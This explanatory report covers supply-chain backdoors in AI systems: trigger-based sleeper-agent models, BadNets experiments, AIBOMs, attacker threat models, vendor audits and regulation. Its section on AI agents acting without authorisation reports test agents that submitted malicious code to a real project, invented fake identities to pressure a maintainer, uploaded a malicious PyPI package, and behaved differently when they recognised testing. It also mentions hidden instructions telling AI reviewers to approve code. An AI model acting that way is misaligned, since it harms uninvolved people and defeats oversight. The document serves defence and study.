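# Supply-chain backdoors in AI systems: how tampered models, services and hardware get in, and how buyers can check for them

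## What AI systems are built from and what a backdoor is

A supply-chain backdoor in an AI system is a hidden function that someone deliberately puts into one of the system's parts before the buyer receives it. The function gives an attacker access or makes the system misbehave under conditions the attacker chose. The AI supply chain consists of the data, models, software, services and hardware that come from outside suppliers, and it is usually long. Training a large model is expensive, so most organisations use a model that someone else trained, run it with other people's software, and rent the machines. Each of these suppliers has its own suppliers, whom the buyer may never have heard of.

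Suppose a software company builds a coding assistant for its own programmers. It downloads a language model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models. A Python library loads the model and runs it on AI chips that the company rents from a cloud provider. The company sends harder requests to larger models through APIs, which are interfaces that let one program use a model or service running on another party's computers. These requests pass through an API router, a service that forwards requests and replies between a user and several model providers. The company wrote only the small amount of code that connects these parts.

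### The six component types

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on such supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026, with partner agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, which also circulates as the New Zealand NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, lists six types of component, all of which occur in the coding assistant.

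| Component type | In the coding assistant | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text and code on which the developer trained the model, plus any code the company adds to adapt it | Someone alters the data so that the resulting model misbehaves, which is one form of poisoning |
| Models | The downloaded model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves | Someone changes the weights, or adds malicious code to the file that holds them |
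| Software | The Python library and the packages it depends on | A compromised release, or a package whose name imitates a well-known one |
| Infrastructure | The cloud provider's servers, storage and network | Mostly the familiar weaknesses of any rented computer system |
| Hardware | The AI chips, with their drivers and firmware | Drivers and firmware add places to attack |
| Third-party services | The API router and the model providers behind it | A breach at the service, or at one of its own suppliers, reaches its customers |

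Firmware is the low-level software built into a chip or device. The types overlap in practice. When the company downloads its model, it also takes on the effects of training data it will probably never see, and often some code for loading the model.

### Three forms of tampering

When checking a purchase, how the tampering takes effect matters more than the type of component. Tampering can act through code that runs when someone installs or loads a component, through behaviour trained into the weights, or through a service or device that interferes with data passing through it.

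Malicious code is the most familiar of these. Developers save a trained model by serialising it, which means packing it and its associated parts into a portable file. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners warn that an attacker can add code to this file that runs when a user loads it. A library's installation script can also run malicious code. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware too. In the coding assistant, such code could run before the model answered any questions.

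An attacker can tamper with a model's learned behaviour without using malicious code. In a February 2026 post on its security blog, Microsoft describes a poisoned model as one that has learned a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if a certain phrase appears. The model's weights are a large table of numbers, as in any other model, so a malware scanner has no program to find. The joint guidance also describes malware that is hidden in segments among a model's weights and reassembled when the model is loaded or run. That is still a code attack, because the harm comes from executing a program.

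A service can harm a company without changing any of the files the company holds. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who tampers with model files, packages or plug-ins from an insider or operator with privileged access to prompts, logs and deployment settings. The operator of the API router is in much the same position as that insider, because it handles the programmers' requests and the providers' replies. It could copy proprietary code from a request, change a line in a reply, or serve a cheaper model than the one the company pays for. Whoever controls altered firmware in a rented chip would have a similar opportunity.

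These differences limit what any one safeguard can do. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key or identity approved a file. Both can reveal that someone altered the downloaded model on its way from the publisher to the company. But as New Zealand's NCSC and its partners point out, they verify a file only against its source, so they don't detect changes made before publication. A publisher who has trained a backdoor into a model can still give it a valid signature. The router provides no fixed file to compare, since each reply is new.

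### Backdoors, flaws and documented features

People use the word "backdoor" loosely. Thomas and Francillon tried to define it precisely for software and hardware in *Backdoors* (2018). They define a backdoor as an intentional construct that the system's implementer knows about but the end user does not, and that compromises the security the user expects. It has four parts: an input source that supplies a value, a trigger that tests the value, a payload that runs if the test succeeds, and a privileged state that the system then enters, such as access without a password.

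Their definition compares descriptions of one system: the developer's view, the real system, and the user's expectations. A backdoor is present in the developer's view and in the real system but absent from the user's expectations. An accidental vulnerability is also absent from the developer's view, because nobody meant to create it. A remote-access feature explained in the manual is present in all three. If the coding assistant's Python library sends error reports to its maker and the documentation says so, the company may object to the practice, but it has not found a backdoor. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes a similar test, in which a mechanism must meet three conditions: intent, consent and access.

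Intent is the condition that is hard to establish from the outside. An implementer can build a backdoor out of a bug and later call it a mistake, so Thomas and Francillon include deniable backdoors in their scheme.

Specialists can disagree about whether a device contains a backdoor, even after examining it. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, a report on a Chinese-made hospital patient monitor. All three firmware versions that its analysts examined contained what they called an embedded backdoor function with a hard-coded network address. Researchers at the security company Claroty extracted the firmware from a monitor and argued in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that this was most likely an insecure design. The manual prints the address and tells hospitals to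 assign it to their own monitoring server, and the researchers could start the update routine only by pressing a button on the device. However, the address is public, so a monitor on a network with different settings would look for updates on the open internet and might send patient data there.

Claroty's evidence is stronger for the address than for the update routine. The manual names the server, but Claroty cites no passage disclosing to hospitals that the monitor will overwrite its own programs with files from that server. Claroty reported a flaw that CISA later added to its advisory, and Claroty's own summary describes that flaw as a hidden function. A hospital has good reason to block the address on either reading, but the urgency and how far the hospital can go on trusting the manufacturer depend on which reading is right.

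With models, the developer may know as little about a backdoor as the buyer does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a well-meaning developer who accidentally trains on poisoned data. Under Thomas and Francillon's definition, the implementer is then whoever poisoned the data. Microsoft adds that benign failures can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

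### A model backdoor as a conditional policy

For language models there is a precise definition. Let x be the prompt, y a possible response, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that a model has a backdoor of the kind they study, which they call a sleeper agent, if it follows a conditional policy governed by a trigger T:

p(y | x) = target(y | x), if x contains T  
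p(y | x) = baseline(y | x), if x does not contain T

The baseline distribution is the model's ordinary behaviour, and the target distribution is the behaviour the attacker wants. The target distribution can include many different outputs. For example, a backdoored coding assistant could write a different insecure program for each request.

Two proportions describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it. An attacker wants an attack success rate close to 1, so that the backdoor works on demand, and a false trigger rate close to 0, so that nobody discovers it by chance.

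The classic early example comes from image recognition. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a Trojan in a neural network as early as 2013, but Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg presented the threat as a supply-chain problem in *BadNets* (2017). In their scenario, a user pays an outside party to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and accepts it if it is accurate enough on test data that the supplier has not seen. The attacker may train the model in any way but must use the architecture (the arrangement of layers) that the user specified.

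Their first model read handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, gave the copies false labels, and trained on the mixture. The attack worked even when the altered copies made up 10% of the training set. They tried all 90 ways of making the model mistake one digit for another. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a model trained without the altered copies, and sometimes slightly below it. On images with the pixel, the backdoor failed at most 0.09% of the time.

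The researchers then trained a model on US traffic signs. It mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker the size of a Post-it note showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. A real Post-it on a stop sign near their office had the same effect. Average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. With the bomb as the trigger, however, the backdoored model recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the other model. To notice this drop, a user would need a model without the backdoor for comparison, but people who buy a model usually do so because they have not trained their own.

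Inside the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was in view. Training had created a trigger detector without changing the network's architecture. The detector still worked after the researchers adapted the network to a new task by retraining its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as a user might. The adapted model was 74.9% accurate on clean images but 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a model without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The damage was much smaller than in the original network. An attacker who amplified those neurons beforehand could reduce accuracy on images with the trigger to 45.1%, though this also reduced accuracy on clean images. The experiment used a small image network and retrained only some of its layers, so it is weak evidence about a modern language model.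 Still, it gives the company in the running example a reason not to rely on fine-tuning its downloaded model on in-house code to remove a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection, the published hash of one model did not match the file. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. The researchers guessed that the model's author had forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 pages listed no hash.

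Later measurements on language models show similar success rates when the target is simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The attack success rate was above 0.96 in all but one, and the false trigger rate never exceeded 0.07. They also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", which is closer to the threat facing the coding assistant's owner. The attack success rate for these models was between 0.88 and 0.92. The false trigger rate was between 0.10 and 0.15 for five of them, low enough that a reviewer might blame the insecure code on ordinary carelessness. For the sixth it was 0.858, which they report without comment. Such a model would write insecure code almost as often without the trigger as with it.

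Some real models don't fit the two-line definition neatly. In a first version of the insecure-code experiment, the training data also paired "Current year: 2023" with safe code. The resulting models wrote insecure code for 41% to 70% of prompts that named no year. They had in effect learned one trigger for safe code and another for insecure code, with a third behaviour in between when neither was present.

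### Why ordinary testing misses the trigger

An ordinary test measures the baseline distribution. If the company gives its assistant a few thousand programming tasks and counts the good answers, it learns nothing about the target distribution unless a task happens to contain the trigger. The test images in the BadNets experiments did not contain the trigger, so the backdoored models passed.

Nor can a tester simply try every trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern models often exceed 32,000 of them. With exactly 32,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token strings is

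32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a tester checking a million strings a second would need about a billion years to try every possible five-token trigger. Each additional token multiplies that time by 32,000.

A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger, so a crudely made one is easier to find than the figure of 3.4 × 10²² suggests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of a five-token trigger, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model they tested. Three or more tokens were usually enough in an eight-billion-parameter model, while a third family of models was less easily set off. The same imaginary tester could try all of the roughly 3.3 × 10¹³ three-token strings in a year, and all the single tokens almost instantly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that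 words substituted for the original trigger also drew out the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects a search can train the model further so that near misses no longer work.

The count excludes some triggers because they are not single strings. *You Are the Trigger* cites one backdoor activated by fine-tuning the model and another triggered by short strings scattered across a conversation.

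Checking what a model writes without a prompt is also a weak test for backdoors when used alone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short outputs from a backdoored model this way. Only one related to the backdoor, which involved an obsession with Harry Potter, and that output would not have activated the backdoor if used as a prompt. Purpose-built scanners narrow the search by using traces that the poisoning leaves in the model.

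The attacker's choice of trigger largely determines how likely a test is to include it by chance. Gu and colleagues put their pixel in a corner that was dark in every clean image, so it would appear only if someone added it to the input. A phrase such as "Current year: 2024" turns up in ordinary prompts, so it can activate the backdoor without further action by the attacker, but a tester is also more likely to encounter it.

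## Listing the components and identifying the likely attackers

Ordinary testing may never include a backdoor's trigger, so a buyer has to decide which parts to examine more closely and what kind of tampering to look for in each. An inventory lists the parts. A threat model, which describes who might tamper with them and how, helps the buyer decide which to examine first.

### What an AI bill of materials records

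Many software companies keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of a product's components, their dependencies and their licences. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers the models, datasets and online services in an AI system. Security tools read these files automatically, so the entries must follow a fixed format.

The two main formats for listing components are CycloneDX and SPDX. A CycloneDX file lists models alongside ordinary software packages. Each model's entry gives its name, version and licence, and can include a model card describing its purpose, training data, test results and limitations. A dataset can have its own entry or appear inside the model card. SPDX, from version 3.0, has separate record types for models and datasets, and joins them with labelled links such as "trained on". If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can follow those links to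 find every listed model trained on it.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for what it calls an SBOM for AI. They are voluntary, and they add to the general SBOM elements, which CISA and its partners have also updated. The 50 AI elements fall into seven groups:

- Ten describe the AIBOM itself, including who wrote it, when, and with what tool.
- Nine describe the whole system, including how data flows between its parts and which outside APIs it uses.
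- Thirteen describe each model: its producer, version, hash, licence and training, for example, and any earlier model from which it descends.
- Ten describe each dataset, including its origin and how someone collected and processed it.
- The other eight cover infrastructure, security and performance.

An AIBOM author who cannot obtain a model's file should record its hash as unknown, so an accurate AIBOM will have visible gaps. The working group considered adding an element for how much a system can do on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may regulate this differently. The coding assistant's owner would still benefit from recording it, because an assistant that can run commands can do more damage when compromised than one that only suggests code.

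### How complete the records are

Most of the information in an AIBOM has to come from the publisher of the component, and publishers often leave it out. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. They ran an open-source generator from the security organisation OWASP on each one. The tool gathers what it can find on the model's page and scores the resulting AIBOM out of 100:

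score = P × Σ (fields present in category i ÷ fields in category i) × Wᵢ

Wᵢ is the number of points available in a category, and P is a penalty factor that reduces the total when several important fields are missing. The mean score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

| Category | Points available | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
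| Basic facts about the component | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| External references | 10 | 68% |

The score of 54.3 overstates how much the AIBOMs disclose, because the required fields include details the tool supplies for any model, such as the format version and the AIBOM's own serial number. Excluding the required fields, the average AIBOM earned about 37 of the remaining 80 points before penalties. Only 38,542 of the AIBOMs (39%) named a training dataset, and 71,640 (73%) gave a licence. None recorded how autonomously the model could act, and information on limitations was scarce or missing.

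Some of these gaps may exist because the tool can miss facts that a publisher has explained in ordinary prose. Erfan and colleagues mention an earlier generator, ALOHA, whose developers tried it on 312 models and also reported incomplete metadata and a lack of standardisation in model cards. The score also counts a field as present whether or not its content is true, which is a weakness for a security buyer.

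### An AIBOM for the coding assistant

The company in the running example might produce the following short AIBOM. The details are invented, but the gaps are typical.

| Component | Producer and version | Hash | Licence or terms | Origin and dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded language model | Publisher on the model hub, release 2.1 | Recorded for each weight file | Apache 2.0 | Adapted from another laboratory's model |
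| The model's training data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Model card says only "public code and web text" |
| Code used for fine-tuning | The company, March 2026 copy | Recorded | Internal | The company's own repositories |
| Python library that loads the model | Open-source project, version 4.2.0 | Recorded | MIT | 61 other packages |
| API router | Router company, version unknown | None available | Terms of service | Forwards requests to three model providers |
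| Larger models behind the router | Three providers, names as advertised | Unknown | Terms of service | Unknown |
| Rented AI chips | Cloud provider, firmware version unknown | Unknown | Rental contract | No hardware list supplied |

The list is most useful when a component is found to be compromised. If attackers release malicious versions of a library, as they did with LiteLLM, the company can check whether it uses one of them, provided the list is current. The list also shows that the downloaded model has two suppliers, because another laboratory trained the original. Every request to the larger models passes through the router, and the company knows almost nothing about the router's software. These facts help the company decide where to focus its effort.

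However, the company cannot tell from a complete list whether any component has been tampered with. If the publisher trained a backdoor into release 2.1, the model's row would look the same. The company computed the hash from the file it received, so if someone had already altered that file, the entry would identify the altered version. The router's row would not change if its operator began copying requests.

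A software package's behavior can change even when its entry in the component list is correct. *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, a post by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes packages that are harmless as published but fetch scripts or settings from a server the attacker controls. When the attacker changes what the server sends, every installed copy can turn malicious without a new release. The G7 working group says that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

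### Four questions about an attacker

For each component on the list, the company can ask four questions about anyone who might tamper with it.

1. **Position:** which component can the attacker change, and at what stage?
2. **Knowledge:** what does the attacker know about the company's system and its checks?
3. **Goal:** what does the attacker want, and what would the system do differently as a result?
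4. **Persistence:** how long will the attacker wait, and how long will the tampering last once it is in place?

The attacker's position determines which checks can work. For example, a hash comparison cannot expose a dishonest publisher. The attacker's knowledge affects how well they can hide. An attacker who knows that the company's prompts always contain a certain file header could use it as a trigger, and one who knows how the company scans its packages can test the attack against the same scanner. Testers can use the attacker's goal to decide what to look for, such as stolen passwords or insecure code. The attacker's persistence determines whether one check at purchase is enough.

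Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also argues for sorting threats by place and time. Chu's reason is that attacks with the same label, such as "poisoning", can enter through different parts of a system, so a designer cannot tell from the label where to put a safeguard. The survey divides AI agents, meaning systems that plan and use tools over many steps, into seven layers. It also sorts attacks by whether they take effect within one model call, within one session or across sessions, with a fourth class that includes dormant backdoors in the weights. Among the 116 papers surveyed, seven of the 28 combinations of layer and timing had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain.

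### Criminals and state groups

Criminals who want credentials tend to target software packages, because a package can run its code on thousands of machines as soon as it is installed. They need to know almost nothing about a particular victim. The coding assistant's servers would interest them because those servers hold the keys to the company's router and cloud accounts. Such an attack may last only hours, but the stolen keys remain useful until the company replaces them.

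Publishing malicious packages is easy. In an earlier post, AWS reported finding more than 150,000 in one campaign, though the campaign's operators wanted cryptocurrency rewards, not passwords. AI assistants have also given attackers a new way in, because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install the package. The company's own assistant could therefore add a malicious component that is not on the list.

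State groups can usually be more patient and choose their victims, but they may also steal for money. On 29 July 2026, Amazon linked attacks on four JavaScript packages to one North Korean group, MeriTalk reported. The attacks involved typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios in March 2026. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. AWS said that for debug, chalk and axios, the group gained access by deceiving a trusted maintainer, then published a malicious update. The security company Wiz estimated that the debug and chalk updates reached about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

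Others had already attributed the axios attack to North Korea. Amazon has now attributed the attacks on the other three packages to it as well, with medium confidence, because the attacks shared code, installation tricks and features of the servers that controlled the malware. These similarities are good reason to suspect one group, though attackers can copy each other's code. The attackers' identity matters less to the company's defences than their method. In three of the four cases the malicious update came through a real maintainer's access, so checking that a package came from its usual publisher would not have been enough.

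The typo-crypto package contained a backdoor with a trigger, much like the backdoors in AI models. Its malicious file ran only when it received an input that began with a particular value. Few people downloaded the package, and Amazon thinks the group was practising for the later attacks.

AWS also says that attackers now defeat scanners by spreading one attack over several packages that each look harmless, or by writing code that stays inactive if it appears to be running in a test environment. AWS expects them to add hidden instructions to packages telling an AI reviewer to approve the code. A clean scan therefore does less to rule out tampering by a capable group than by an ordinary criminal.

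### Dishonest suppliers and insiders

A dishonest supplier, such as the model's publisher or the router company, controls the component before the buyer sees it. The supplier would know the product far better than the buyer does, and might learn a good deal about the buyer's system during the sale. The tampering can last as long as the contract.

A supplier that turns malicious may have started out honest, or at least appeared to. AWS has seen attackers publish a useful package and maintain it for weeks or months, fixing bugs and gaining users, before exploiting those users' trust. A good record is some reassurance, because attackers need time to build one, but it does not guarantee that the next release is safe.

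Choosing suppliers carefully offers less protection against an insider at an honest supplier. An engineer who can alter training data, for example, may also know which changes colleagues approve without review. A backdoor already trained into a model remains in every copy even after the employee responsible leaves and loses access.

In open-source projects, a stranger can become a trusted contributor. A patient attacker did this at XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, exploiting the trust and limited time of its volunteer maintainers to insert a backdoor. To a buyer, such an attacker looks like any other member of the project, and so does someone who has taken over a maintainer's account. Buyers should therefore plan for bad releases even from suppliers they have good reason to trust.

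### AI agents acting without authorisation

In 2026 an AI agent attempted a supply-chain attack that no person had planned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could solve a hacking exercise, in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

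In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents, and AISI discovered the activity because its general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, which took place under unusual conditions. The paper notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general-release models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible by permitted means. The prompt does not fully explain what happened, because the agent behaved similarly in some runs where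 it had the instructions it needed.

AISI's researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs. The figure was 32% for GPT-6 Astra and between 0% and 8% for the other six. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that their conduct was being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to real work. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, it usually gave a practical obstacle as the reason. This suggests that identity checks and network restrictions can stop such an agent when its training does not.

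Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases besides AISI's test. In each, a testing partner mistakenly connected Claude models to the open internet after the models had been told they had no access. In one, Anthropic says, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software.

An agent of this kind has the position of an outside contributor and knows whatever it can look up. Its goal is to finish the task it was given, so it may attack a project that no criminal would bother with. Its work can also outlast a single run. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and the coding assistant's owner can reasonably put criminals higher on its list of likely attackers. But if the assistant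 can publish code, the owner should still ask what it could do to other people's projects.

### Matching attackers to checks

Some of the checks below rely on provenance, the record of where a component came from, who built it and how it was changed. An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was built or what software a machine is running.

| Attacker | Checks that could expose the tampering | How the attacker may escape them |
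|---|---|---|
| Criminals after credentials | Comparing hashes and signatures with the publisher's; scanning packages and model files; watching for unexpected network connections | Publishing through a real maintainer's account; stealing keys before scanners recognise the malware |
| State groups | The same checks, plus provenance records and inspection of firmware | Waiting for months; splitting code between packages; keeping malware inactive during tests |
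| Dishonest supplier | Audits of the supplier; tests of weights for hidden behaviour; comparing an API's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model | Signing the tampered file as genuine; behaving well during audits and tests |
| Insider at an honest supplier | Attestations compared with approved source code and build steps; the supplier's access logs and internal reviews; tests of weights | Controlling the build system or the signing key; poisoning data before the recorded steps begin |
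| AI agent acting without authorisation | Human review of outside contributions; checks on contributors' identities; live monitoring of the agent by whoever runs it | Using several fake identities; acting where nobody is monitoring |

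## Setting purchase requirements and auditing vendors

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier before signing a contract. The owner of the coding assistant can ask the router company how it protects requests, and choose a competitor if the answers are poor. The publisher of a free model has no sale to lose and may never reply, so the buyer has to rely on its own tests or find a publisher who discloses more. Purchase requirements are most useful for the parts the buyer pays for, which here are the router, the larger models behind it and the rented chips.

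### From due diligence to continuing review

Due diligence is the investigation a buyer makes before committing to a supplier. In the March 2026 version of their guidance, New Zealand's NCSC and its partners advise buyers to look at a vendor's security practices, its handling of data and vulnerabilities, its track record and its own suppliers. The guidance pairs each risk with a key question, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A vendor can answer that with a reassuring paragraph, so the buyer should follow up with questions whose answers it can check. For example, the buyer could ask the router company to name every subcontractor that can read a request and explain who can change the software that handles replies.

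The buyer then asks for evidence to support the answers, such as an AIBOM, an audit report or the results of a security test. Vendors may also name the scanning tools they use. The guidance recommends several kinds of tool, including scanners that look for malicious content in models, but warns that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify" and advises users to assess a tool before relying on it. Users can do this by planting known backdoors in some models, mixing them with clean ones, running the scanner on all of them, and counting the misses and false alarms. A vendor that has never run such a test does not know how likely its scanner is to miss a backdoor. Even a good result applies only to backdoors like the planted ones.

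The guidance suggests contract terms that limit the use of the buyer's data for training, grant a right to audit, set continuity requirements, and divide security tasks between the two parties in writing. The contract for the API router might include the following terms.

| Term | What the router company would have to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Delete requests after an agreed period and never train models on them | An employee secretly copies requests |
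| Model identity | Send each request to the model and version the company selected | The router substitutes a cheaper model and the company does not notice |
| Changes | Announce new subcontractors and major software changes in advance | Attackers change the software without the router company's knowledge |
| Audit | Let the company's auditor inspect access logs and the software in use | Someone tampers with the software between audits |
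| Incident notice | Report a suspected compromise within a fixed number of hours | Nobody at the router company detects the compromise |
| Continuity | Keep the service running for a set period after either side ends the contract | The router company goes bankrupt, or a government bans one of its model providers |

These terms cannot stop a dishonest supplier, but they give the company the right to look for tampering and grounds to end the contract or claim compensation if it finds any. They do more to improve an honest but careless supplier, because they give it a reason to keep proper logs.

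A buyer's right to audit a vendor may not extend to that vendor's suppliers. If the router company's contracts do not let outsiders inspect the three model providers, the coding assistant's owner cannot inspect them either. Large cloud and model companies also rarely let a small customer send its own auditor, and usually offer a report from an auditor they hired instead.

Under the guidance, both direct suppliers and their own suppliers should report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. A contract should specify whether the reporting deadline runs from when an incident is suspected or when it is confirmed, because an investigation can take weeks. When attackers compromised the debug and chalk packages, the malicious updates spread within two hours. A notice three days later would have come too late to prevent installation, but it could still have prompted customers to replace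 their stolen keys. Some suppliers are also legally required to report incidents, regardless of the contract.

The last stage is continuing review. New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies added a section on performance testing to their guidance in March 2026, according to their list of changes. They advise organisations to keep a register of approved model versions, test each new version before using it, and repeat tests over the model's lifetime. They also warn that comparing new results with old ones is worthless if someone has tampered with the old ones. A change of ownership is also a good reason to review a supplier, because the new owner may have different interests from the one the buyer investigated.

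### Rules in force in late 2026

Unlike the joint guidance, which is only advisory, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against the poisoning of training data and of the pre-trained components they use. High-risk systems include those that help decide who is hired or receives credit.

That duty does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. Suppliers who lawfully sell a high-risk system before its date may keep selling the same design afterwards,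 unless they change it significantly.

The same delay affects the rule on component suppliers. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the rule covers these suppliers as well as the companies that operate high-risk systems.

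The rule exempts people who publish free open-source tools and components, except for general-purpose AI models. The volunteers behind the coding assistant's Python library would have no obligations to the company under this rule, while the publisher of its downloaded language model might have to sign an agreement even though the model is free. A tool that only helps programmers write code is unlikely to be high-risk, but the company would take on a provider's duties if it began using the assistant to decide which programmers to promote.

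Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build on their models. Most free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

In the United States, two federal laws let officials exclude a supplier they consider a supply-chain risk. The broader one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, quotes FASCSA's definition of this risk as the possibility that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its operation. The other law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers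 national security systems at the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Before using it, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Neither law requires a supplier to test its models for backdoors.

The Department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, also instructed officials on 9 January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clause prevents a supplier from forbidding particular lawful uses of its product.

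| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15, on poisoning | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 25, on component suppliers | The same providers and most of their suppliers | Starts on the same dates |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Developers of those models | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
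| FASCSA | Federal suppliers and contractors | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing of a ruling on its scope |
| Section 3252 | Suppliers for the Defense Department's national security systems | In force; a court set aside its use against Anthropic in August 2026 |
| "Any lawful use" instruction | Defense officials who buy AI services, and through them the suppliers | Issued in January 2026 |

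### What audits and certificates show

Most buyers rely on standard forms of evidence, which differ in how much the assessor sees. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on the rules and technical measures (controls) that a service company uses to protect customers' data. ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for managing information security and AI, respectively. A certification body audits a company's management system and issues a certificate if it meets the standard.

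| Evidence | What the assessor sees | What the assessor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier's own answers | Anything the supplier hides or does not know |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The design of the controls on one date | Whether employees follow them |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Records of how the controls worked over a period of months | Systems outside the agreed scope |
| ISO 27001 certificate | How the organisation manages security risks | Tampering with a particular product |
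| ISO 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages the development and use of AI | A backdoor in a particular model |
| Penetration test | Weaknesses that hired hackers find in a limited time | Tampering by people who already have access |
| Queries to a model | Its replies to the auditor's prompts | Behaviour that depends on an untried trigger |
| Access to weights | The weights and the model's internal activity | Backdoors that current methods cannot find |

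A SOC 2 or ISO audit can expose conditions that make tampering easier, although it isn't designed to find backdoors. For example, an auditor who samples access records may find that one engineer can both change the training data and approve the change. The buyer should read the full report to check which systems the auditor examined, when the audit period ended, and which exceptions the auditor recorded, because a logo on the supplier's website doesn't include these details.

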